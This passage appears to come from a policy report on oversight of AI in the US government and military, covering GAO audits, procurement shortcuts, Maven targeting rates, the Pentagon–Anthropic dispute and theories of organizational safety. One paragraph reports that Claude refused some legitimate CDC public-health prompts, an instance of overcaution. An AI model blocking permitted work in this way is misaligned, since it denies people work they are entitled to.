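Nine components had at least begun to set up oversight bodies, and seven had taken steps toward assigning them work. Most were therefore building some oversight of their own even while the central council wasn't meeting, which is evidence that oversight doesn't have to come from the center.

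The six that had identified risks had at least looked for them, so they are not necessarily more worrying than the four that had identified none. Those four may have safe systems, or they may not have looked for risks.

GAO warned that these ten cases can't show how common anything is across the department. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three answers of "don't know" would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The components also described their own work. The survey closed on August 14, 2025, the day of Feinberg's memo, so it can't show how the AI office's move or the later strategy affected oversight.

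Two of the complaints are still useful because they describe problems a component can hardly solve alone. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that vendors of proprietary models disclosed too little about their data and algorithms. A central office could install the tools once for everyone, and a vendor that ignores one program manager might pay more attention to an office negotiating for the whole department.

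GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR. A recommendation from an earlier GAO review, that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, also remained open. GAO's appeal to Congress concerns older recommendations of this kind.

The audit shows that a department can greatly increase its central power to deploy AI while leaving seven positions vacant in the central office that checks it. It doesn't establish whether central power to deploy weakens central power to check.

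### Leaving more to the units

The Pentagon has also been giving its components more discretion. The 2022 plan assigned specific tasks to specific organizations. A 2023 strategy directed components to carry it out according to their own assessment of how mature they were. The 2026 strategy goes further and puts competition above centralized planning. Small teams try out AI, and the most successful get the money. The strategy keeps central control mostly over things that make adoption faster, such as access to data, quick updates to new models, and measurements of speed and use.

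Civil agencies have many more central rules on paper. In 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive branch groups with some role in overseeing AI. But the most important safeguards are the budget office's minimum practices for high-impact AI, which the agencies apply themselves and their chief AI officers can waive in writing.

Giving components discretion has advantages beyond local knowledge of the work, since a single standard may suit neither a payroll chatbot nor a targeting system. But while a large service can hire its own testers, a small agency may have none, and its systems go unexamined if nobody at the center keeps track.

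The British Ministry of Defence has tried to combine discretion with personal responsibility. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI requires the ministry's main organizations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their own organization applies the ministry's ethical principles, so an auditor who finds an untested system in the Royal Navy should know whom to ask. The Pentagon has similar officials. Naming Responsible AI leads in its components was among the first tasks completed under its 2022 plan. The main difference is that the British officers work under a binding directive, while the American tenets rest on a memo.

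A network of this kind spreads knowledge of AI's risks without requiring a large central staff. But an officer inside the navy may find it hard to stop a system the navy's leaders want. Ten officers who rarely meet may also examine the same vendor's model ten times, each too briefly to find much. Besides appointing these officers, Britain needs a center that shares their results and backs them up when they refuse a system.

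### A push from the top that cost technical staff

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, shows how central authority can affect the number of people available to provide oversight. President Trump created it in January 2025 by renaming the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists. He ordered agency heads to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems, so an agency that objected was opposing the White House.

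This authority helped get AI into offices quickly. In March 2025, Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had released a chatbot to 1,500 employees. The agency's engineers had begun the work before DOGE arrived, and DOGE sped it up.

The same campaign drove out technologists. According to the Associated Press, about 40 people from the former Digital Service lost their jobs in February 2025, and 21 of the roughly 65 who remained then resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems. On March 1, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a group that helped other agencies build software and avoid bad contracts. Politico reported in April that nearly all Defense Digital Service staff were resigning because of pressure from DOGE.

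The Defense Digital Service was one of the four organizations that Hicks had merged into the Pentagon's AI office. It had started Hack the Pentagon, a program that pays outsiders to find security flaws in the department's systems. When its staff left, the AI office lost people who knew how to build software and how to have outsiders test it for flaws before an enemy could exploit them.

These reports count the people who left, not the tests they would have run. Many of them did not work on AI, and some might have left under any new administration. The government has since tried to recruit replacements, announcing a US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists. Even so, losing experienced engineers is unlikely to have improved anyone's ability to check AI. Senior officials can order a chatbot for every employee and have it in place within weeks, but rebuilding a good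 technical team is likely to take years.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is now planning an even larger concentration of authority. On September 30, 2026, Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the military. The command would have "service-like authorities," powers over people, budgets and purchasing that normally belong to a service such as the Army. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command.

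The plan would give one command authority over a whole class of weapons, but the team's leaders want to push purchasing decisions and money down to front-line troops. They intend to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that the military can produce in quantity, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Front-line troops will find some faults quickly. If a drone loses its signal and crashes, its operator knows at once. But she may never learn that its software mistook a civilian truck for a military one, especially if she has moved on by the time anyone inspects the wreck. Measuring speed encourages people to fix the first kind of fault but does little to get the second kind fixed.

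A memo of November 30 set the next steps. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

- guidance to the joint force, and instructions to the services on careers in robotics, by December 4
- talks with Congress about the command's powers by December 31
- a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027
- initial operations by October 1, 2027

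None of these milestones concerns testing, and neither does the memo's mission statement, which is about building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. The command could still use outside testers, such as the department's operational test office, or build its own test staff. Project Agincourt's leaders have also written that "urgency does not excuse imprecision."

Former defense officials and contracting experts told The Intercept that the plan invites waste, fraud and abuse, and the outlet reported that the command's purchasing powers would thwart effective oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon under Hegseth plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). This is a forecast about an organization that doesn't exist yet and whose final powers are still being negotiated.

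A lack of money need not prevent checking. Inside Government Contracts reports that the department's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million. One percent of that $54 billion would be more than twice the group's earlier budget.

It may be harder to establish who is responsible. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes another official, who reports to the deputy secretary, the "single joint integrator" for all unmanned and autonomous programs. Unless somebody divides the work clearly, the command, the portfolio manager and the AI office could each refer an auditor's question about a faulty drone to one of the others.

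Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. Special Operations Command has bought its own specialized equipment since the late 1980s, and in 2016 Congress strengthened a civilian assistant secretary's authority to supervise how the command is run. Creating the new command also requires legislation, so lawmakers could insist on a separate testing office with its own budget and the right to ground a system. But according to the November memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law, the secretary can delegate powers he already has. The new command's builders could then start buying weapons before anyone has decided who will check them.

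## Procurement agility: what a faster purchase keeps and what it drops

Procurement agility, the ability to buy, change and drop a product quickly, can help or hurt oversight. Before an agency signs a contract, it can ask vendors for test results, compare their products and decline to buy. After it signs, it can usually get only what the contract promises. An agency that waits until a system is in use to decide who will check it has therefore missed several good chances to check it. Buying in a hurry may also mean skipping some of those chances, but an agency that can drop a product quickly can still reject it after signing.

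### A conventional purchase, step by step

Suppose an agency wants software that finds damaged houses in aerial photographs after a hurricane. A conventional purchase takes it through roughly seven steps.

| Step | What the agency does | What an overseer can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Writes down what the software must do | A standard, such as finding 90 percent of damaged houses |
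| Competition | Invites offers and compares them | Evidence of how rival products perform |
| Contract | Agrees on price, rights and duties | Access to data, logs and test results |
| Security approval | Decides whether the software may run on its network | A list of security weaknesses |
| Performance test | Runs the software on photographs with known answers | An error rate |
| Fielding | Trains staff and puts the software into use | Reports of mistakes in real work |
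| Monitoring | Keeps checking samples of the output | Early warning that errors are increasing |

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. If a test shows that the software finds only 70 percent of damaged houses, but the agency never wrote down that it wanted 90 percent, the vendor can reply that it delivered what it promised. If the contract gives the agency no right to the software's outputs, the agency may not be able to run the test.

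GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that, according to leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, can take two years to award. The approval process alone can take up to a year. These delays hurt oversight as well as adoption, because by the time the agency signs, its test plan may be written for a model the vendor no longer sells.

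### Which steps the fast routes shorten

Congress lets some agencies, including the Defense Department, buy through "other transaction agreements," which are mostly exempt from the standard federal purchasing rules. They are meant to attract companies that don't usually sell to the government and don't want to set up a special accounting system for it. In July 2025 the department used them to make deals with four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million each. These agreements mainly shorten the contracting step. The two sides can include any testing clause they like, but fewer rules require one, and GAO has warned that the agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

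A commercial solicitation (the Pentagon's version is a commercial solutions opening) shortens the requirement and competition steps. The agency describes a problem, such as finding damaged houses within six hours of a storm, without specifying how to build the product. Companies send short proposals, the agency tries out the best, and a successful trial can lead to a larger order without a new competition. The trial is a real opportunity for oversight if the agency decides beforehand what counts as success, because almost any trial can be called successful if the agency decides afterward.

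Agencies can also order from a contract that somebody else has negotiated. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did this to get generative AI that helps communities write plans for natural disasters, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. Officials told GAO that under the existing terms they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

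Sometimes an agency acquires AI without trying to. The General Services Administration (GSA) bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered an extra that GSA hadn't specified, a chatbot. An AI feature added this way can skip every step before deployment unless somebody notices it.

The security step has a shortcut called reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the review. In the January strategy, Hegseth asked the Chief Digital and AI Office for "rapid" reciprocity, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Progress seems slow. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authority to operate can take twelve to eighteen months, and that no department decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey reported getting one in under six months. Offices that claimed to accept another's approval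 often redid the whole review.

### Security approval and performance testing

The authority to operate is a security approval that does not assess accuracy, so granting it faster need not weaken oversight of how well a system works.

Kane and Chaudhry therefore want the Pentagon to give frequently updated models a provisional security approval and then monitor them continuously. They would keep a separate performance test that every model has to pass, however quickly it received security approval.

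Suppose an agency spends fifteen months on security approval and one month on performance testing. If it cuts the approval to three months and doubles the testing to two, it fields the system eleven months earlier and knows more about how it performs. But the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board may then see the performance test as the next delay to waive.

Reciprocity also works better for security reviews than for performance tests. If the Navy has examined a particular version of a program on a particular cloud service, the Army can reasonably rely on much of that work. But FEMA officials who used AI to assess storm damage expected it to be less accurate on images from regions not in its training data, so a test result from one region would be a poor reason to skip testing in another.

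The budget office's purchasing guidance for civil agencies is firmer about security than early testing. In GAO's summary, agencies "should" get an authority to operate before deployment but are "encouraged" to test a product before signing a contract for it.

### What quick buying can give an overseer

GAO's review covered 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA and GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the cases for variety, so the results can't show how common any finding is across the government. But in several cases, quick or flexible buying helped officials find out whether a product was any good.

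Officials running Project Maven gave small contracts to several AI vendors and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. GSA does something similar for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' chatbots. GSA staff run the same tests on the leading models over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. The tests would also show whether a new version had become worse at something. GSA can compare the models because it isn't tied to one of them.

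Dropping a product can be good oversight too. The VA commissioned a tool to read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, then retired it in January 2023, before full use, because it didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. The Army turned down proposals for a new combat vehicle's targeting software, which would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licensing fees.

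The VA did not record any lessons from its decision, although it had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI, because none of their policies required it. Officials at all four, and at the Commerce Department, told GAO they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that the four agencies collect and share such lessons, and they agreed. Until they do, another agency can still buy a bad product that one agency has quickly dropped.

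### What a hurried contract can leave out

An agency that signs quickly may find out later that it lacks rights it needs. FEMA couldn't share the results of its damage-assessment software with state governments and other federal agencies because it hadn't secured the necessary data rights at the start. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations for the same reason. Testers have similar needs, including copies of the outputs, a record of which model version produced them, and permission to run the system on test cases. An agency can ask for all this later, but by then its staff may depend on the product and the vendor has little reason to offer good terms.

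Without such access, the agency may have to rely on the vendor's own test results. Suppose a vendor tests its software on 1,000 sharp photographs taken in good weather and finds 95 percent of the damaged houses. The agency's photographs have clouds in them, and the software finds 70 percent. The vendor reported its result truthfully, but only the second figure is useful to the agency. Under the budget office's guidance, agencies that conduct an independent evaluation are to use data that the vendor can't see and that resemble real use as closely as possible.

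Every agency GAO interviewed was short of people who knew how to run such a test. A VA team buying AI to help process benefit claims struggled even to write good criteria for choosing a vendor. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined tests don't yet exist for all kinds of AI, so an agency can't simply buy a standard one.

Dependence on a single vendor is harder to see at the time of purchase. An agency may need only 30 days to start using a model but 18 months to replace it, because by then its staff have built their routines around the model and other software relies on it. A vendor that knows the agency cannot easily leave can be slow to fix faults.

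On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of advanced-AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having eight makes it easier to leave any one of them, but it also means more models to test. If each vendor released a new model every three months, the department would have 32 models to test each year. At four weeks each, testing would take 128 weeks of work, or most of a year for three teams. The Pentagon could easily afford three teams, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

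### Buying AI as making policy

In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that an agency that buys a machine learning system also acquires the designers' choices about what to predict, which data to use, and which kinds of error to accept. If officials made the same choices in a regulation, they would normally have to explain them and let the public comment. Purchasing rules mostly concern fair prices and fair treatment of sellers, so a vendor can end up making policy without anyone having decided that it should.

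For example, a benefits agency might buy software that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. If the agency investigates every claim that scores above 80, it looks at 150 claims, catches 100 frauds, and wrongly suspects 50 people. If it investigates every claim above 60, it looks at 600, catches 160 frauds, and wrongly suspects 440 people. Whether catching 60 more frauds is worth investigating 390 more innocent people is a political question, but the vendor decides it if the software arrives set to 60 and nobody changes the setting.

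Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to identify the policy choices built into AI systems, discuss them with experts and the public, and prefer systems that let officials see and challenge those choices. This takes time and would be unnecessary for a chatbot that answers questions about broken radiators. A sensible compromise is to require it only for systems that affect people's rights or safety, which the budget office already treats separately. But an agency has to notice the policy choice first. The natural time to do so is when officials write the requirement, and several of the fast routes shorten or skip that step.

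### Project Maven, from 2017 to the war with Iran

Project Maven is an example of a military buying AI quickly and then using it for nine years. It began in 2017 as a way to analyze drone video. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and the project continued with other companies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now uses Maven to search imagery for potential targets, which people then assess. Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, the software that commanders use.

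Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts didn't define. They have since written more specific terms on data rights and are adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also brought software engineers and test officials onto the team.

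These are real improvements, and they came from experience, as people who expect organizations to learn oversight by adopting AI would predict, but they came late. GAO wrote in a 2026 report that officials were "now adding" the performance requirements. By then, the military had already used Maven in a war.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had spent years trying out Maven in exercises. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had some 2,000. That makes the military's interest in the system easy to understand. However, the comparison measures output and not accuracy, and an exercise is easier than a war.

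The corps also produced the most recent public accuracy figures, which date from 2024 and are 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts. These figures combine different kinds of mistakes. Missing a missile launcher and mistaking a fuel truck for one both count as errors, but only the second could lead to an attack on the wrong people.

Far more information is public about Maven's speed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the geospatial agency for the daily figures below. The number for the first 24 hours comes from Kane and Chaudhry.

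| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Targets processed per day before computer vision | Fewer than 100 |
| Targets processed per day with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Targets processed per day after the addition of Claude, a large language model | 5,000 |
| Targets generated and prioritized in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran | About 1,000 |
| Targets struck in the first 38 days of the war | More than 13,000 |

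The military struck about 13,000 targets over those 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could process 13,000 targets in under three days. But people may reject a processed target, save it for later or look at it again, so applying the 60 percent figure to the 13,000 would not show how many strikes were mistakes.

Speed affects how much checking is possible. Reviewing 5,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 833 hours, which would occupy roughly 70 people for one twelve-hour shift. In the same shift, a cell of 20 people would have less than three minutes for each target. Israel's reported use of Lavender raised the same problem.

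The military has not published how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, how many of its suggestions people rejected, or how many strikes resulted from a wrong identification that a person had approved. Kane and Chaudhry think people inside the program don't know the first number either, but outsiders can't easily confirm this because any such record would probably be classified.

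Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, adds that the faster targeting has not brought strategic success in Iran. He wants the Pentagon to buy and discard technology more quickly, and to modernize its testing rather than gut it.

### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon wants to get new models even faster than it got Maven's, but accounts of the January strategy's 30-day rule differ slightly. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) describes the rule as a capability vendors must have, and the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), is similar. GovCIO Media reports that the department must actually deploy the models within 30 days of their public release. If the rule only requires the ability to deploy in that time, the department may still test a model and decline it, but a requirement to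 deploy would limit it to tests that fit within the 30 days and leave it no good way to respond if the model failed.

A test can fit within 30 days if most of the work happens beforehand. The department could keep a few thousand images with known answers and a file of every serious mistake that earlier models made, then test a new model on all of them in a few days. It would take longer to find out how operators behave with the new model, for example whether its more fluent explanations make them less careful. The department could limit the model to low-stakes work until it has studied how operators use it.

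President Trump went further on June 5, 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the military and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum also requires deployment within a month. The published text contains no such deadline, though it promised a classified annex, and the 30-day rule appears to come from the January strategy.

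NSPM-11 also contains a good deal about oversight. Trump asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security within the same 120 days, and for a test range if Congress funds one. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable, and their leaders remain accountable for obeying the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed the language on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry make the more practical objection that the memorandum neither names an office to make sure AI is reliable nor directs any funding to that work.

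Under the memorandum, no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system the government depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on changes would help testers, who need to know when a model has changed so they can test it again. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Kane and Chaudhry read this as a response to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and worry that it rewards vendors for imposing fewer limits at a time when the Pentagon can't check their products independently.

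### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth's January strategy required the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days.

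Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

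The government mainly argues that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the commanders they appoint, and that a company that sells software to the military shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that the department had other vendors who had never raised them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. A commander planning a mission does need to know that her software will work. The government also told the court that it could no longer trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models after the company's public criticism.

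Anthropic based its argument on what Claude can do. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another vendor. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

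Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the results conflict. On August 27, the federal court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misused the statute. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also said the department was free to choose another vendor. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

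On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled 2–1 for the government under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

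The dispute also shows how hard it is to drop a vendor. In March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that it was contradictory to call the company a risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The government could fairly reply that removing software abruptly during a war might be more dangerous than leaving it in place. Either way, the Pentagon had adopted Claude too thoroughly to remove it quickly, even after the secretary had declared it a threat.

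### Whether a seller's limits can replace a buyer's oversight

Anthropic was a cautious vendor, but it was poorly placed to supervise the Pentagon. The California court treated it as undisputed that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the department used Claude. The military version recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from the department or a whistleblower.

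A vendor can build some limits into a model by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A built-in refusal can stop a use that a contract only forbids, but it can also block legitimate public health work, and the company decides which requests the model refuses.

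Usage limits also don't address mistakes in the uses they allow. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but in Maven people assess the targets before anyone strikes them. The military could have obeyed both limits while Claude helped process 5,000 targets a day, and nobody would have learned from the limits how many were wrong.

The limits can also disappear if a competitor offers to work without them. Within about two months of the breakdown, the Pentagon had approved eight vendors for its most sensitive networks. A company answers to its owners and can change its terms at any time, so voters who approve of its current policy have no say if that policy changes. This is a good reason not to leave military policy to vendors, whatever one thinks of these two limits.

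But a seller's objection can still be informative. Anthropic knows a great deal about how Claude fails, and a vendor that says its product isn't ready for a task gives up money by saying so. A sensible buyer would ask to see the test results behind the warning and then run its own tests. The dispute also forced a public argument about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Mulligan and Bamberger would presumably welcome that argument, although it is odd to hold it under a contract deadline set by the buyer.

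The "any lawful use" clause leaves the same gap. The law can permit a use for which a model is far too unreliable, so a commander can't learn from a lawyer's approval whether the software will recognize a school. Kane and Chaudhry think that private companies shouldn't make such core policy decisions, but also that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of how to use AI. Congress had authorized a place to test military AI, a team to evaluate it, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for it. By August 2026, the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

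## Tolerance for risk: who takes the chance and who bears the loss

An agency takes a risk when it uses an AI system before anyone has tested it, and also when it keeps using an old method while it waits. Risk tolerance is the willingness to act before the likelihood and consequences of failure are well known. People who want faster adoption usually ask for more risk tolerance, but they can mean very different things. They may want officials to accept the risk that a project will fail and waste money, that colleagues will blame them for reporting a fault, or that the system will hurt somebody else.

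### Failed projects, blame and harm to others

Tolerance for failed projects helps oversight, because a test is useful only to people who can accept a bad result. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted one when it dropped its tool for spotting suicidal thinking. Ukrainian units are also willing to abandon cheap drones that don't work. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler.

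It also helps if people can safely admit mistakes, even expensive ones, since somebody has to report the bad result. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm, who studied how organizations avoid failure, described a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported it, and the ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day his superiors commended him in a ceremony on deck.

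The US Army did roughly the opposite when it paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, starting in 2014. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't handle weather that an Apache could, so units began leaving it behind when they deployed. But as Steckler recounts, the Army promoted people who reported success and gave junior leaders few ways to report problems. It named his own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the program would end, the Army was still publishing papers praising it, and it kept the program until 2025. The Army was willing to try the pairing but lacked people who would risk their careers by saying that it didn't work.

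Leaders who tolerate harm to others may do without oversight. If they have already decided that a system's benefits outweigh whatever harm it does, knowing its error rate can't change their minds, so they have little reason to pay to measure it. In two American military cases, the people who took the chance did not use the equipment themselves. The military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed marines, and in the early 2000s the Army issued body armor that nobody had tested.

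Accepting some harm is sometimes justified, and commanders and drug regulators have to do it. But they can weigh the harm only if someone has estimated how large it is and who will suffer it.

Most research on risk in government does not separate these attitudes. In *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations* (1998), Barry Bozeman and Gordon Kingsley asked managers how willing the people around them were to take risks. Public organizations were not clearly more timid than private ones. Managers saw more risk-taking where top managers trusted employees and the mission was clear, and less where there was more red tape, promotion was only weakly tied to performance, and elected officials were more involved.

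Trust in employees and a clear mission should also make people more willing to report faults, so part of this risk culture probably helps oversight. Red tape and elected officials are harder to judge, because some of what gets called red tape is safety testing, and some elected officials are doing their job. A manager who calls her agency bold may mean that it runs trials of ten products and drops eight, or that it skips the trials, and readers can't tell which from the survey.

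### Can an organization run dangerous technology safely?

Social scientists have long disagreed about organizations that must keep failures rare. Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, a large electric utility and the Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which had far fewer serious accidents than would be expected in such dangerous work. The researchers credited constant training, backup staff and equipment, rewards for reporting errors, and letting whoever knew most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

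Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Safety devices may not help, because each one adds another part. Managers can't easily solve the problem through better organization either, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgment, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

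Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. In one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive out and stop them on the runway.

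No nuclear weapon went off by accident, which is a better record than Perrow's theory might suggest. But Sagan found many near misses, and he found that the organizations involved often hid them or explained them away to protect themselves. He mostly sided with Perrow. La Porte and his colleagues objected that they had described how some organizations manage danger and had never claimed that any of them could do so forever.

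Neither camp thinks that an organization becomes safe by using dangerous technology a lot. La Porte's organizations learned from small errors and rehearsal because they couldn't risk learning from disasters. The Pentagon's plan to learn faster through failure works for a tool that drafts memos. But Perrow would see both of his warning signs in a targeting system that links image recognition, a language model and several databases, and runs faster than its operators can follow.

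Mistakes are also easier to see on an aircraft carrier than in most uses of AI, because everyone on deck sees when a landing goes wrong. An agency that wants to copy the carriers' habits first has to look for its errors.

### How an exception becomes the standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how capable people come to accept a danger they once would have refused. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The joints of its booster rockets relied on rubber rings to hold back hot gas, and the engineers had not expected the gas to damage the rings at all.

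On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged a rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of the boosters. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and they judged the risk acceptable. They accepted later damage that fell within that limit, and when they found worse damage, they analyzed it and widened the limit. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. By then they were arguing against a long record of safe flights, and their managers overruled them.

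Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each exception that ends well becomes the new standard, and people judge the next exception against it. She found little deliberate rule-breaking. The engineers followed their procedures and documented their reasons, and every step looked small. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of another shuttle, *Columbia*, found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes on the spacecraft through much the same process.

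A record of success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, the program would still have had about a 38 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.96²⁴). Those 24 flights therefore couldn't rule out a one-in-25 chance of killing the crew, a risk nobody would knowingly ask astronauts to take.

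NASA's engineers were as skilled as any government has had, and they wanted the shuttle to work. This is a problem for the view that technical talent brings good oversight. The engineers learned a great deal from flying the shuttle, but they also came to believe that the damage didn't matter. They needed someone who still held to the original standard and could refuse to launch.

An agency can gradually accept more risk with AI in the same way. It skips the four-week test for one urgent model update and hears no complaints, so it skips the next, and after a year only nervous people ask for the test. This can happen even more easily than at NASA, where engineers at least recovered the boosters after each flight and examined the O-rings.

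### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

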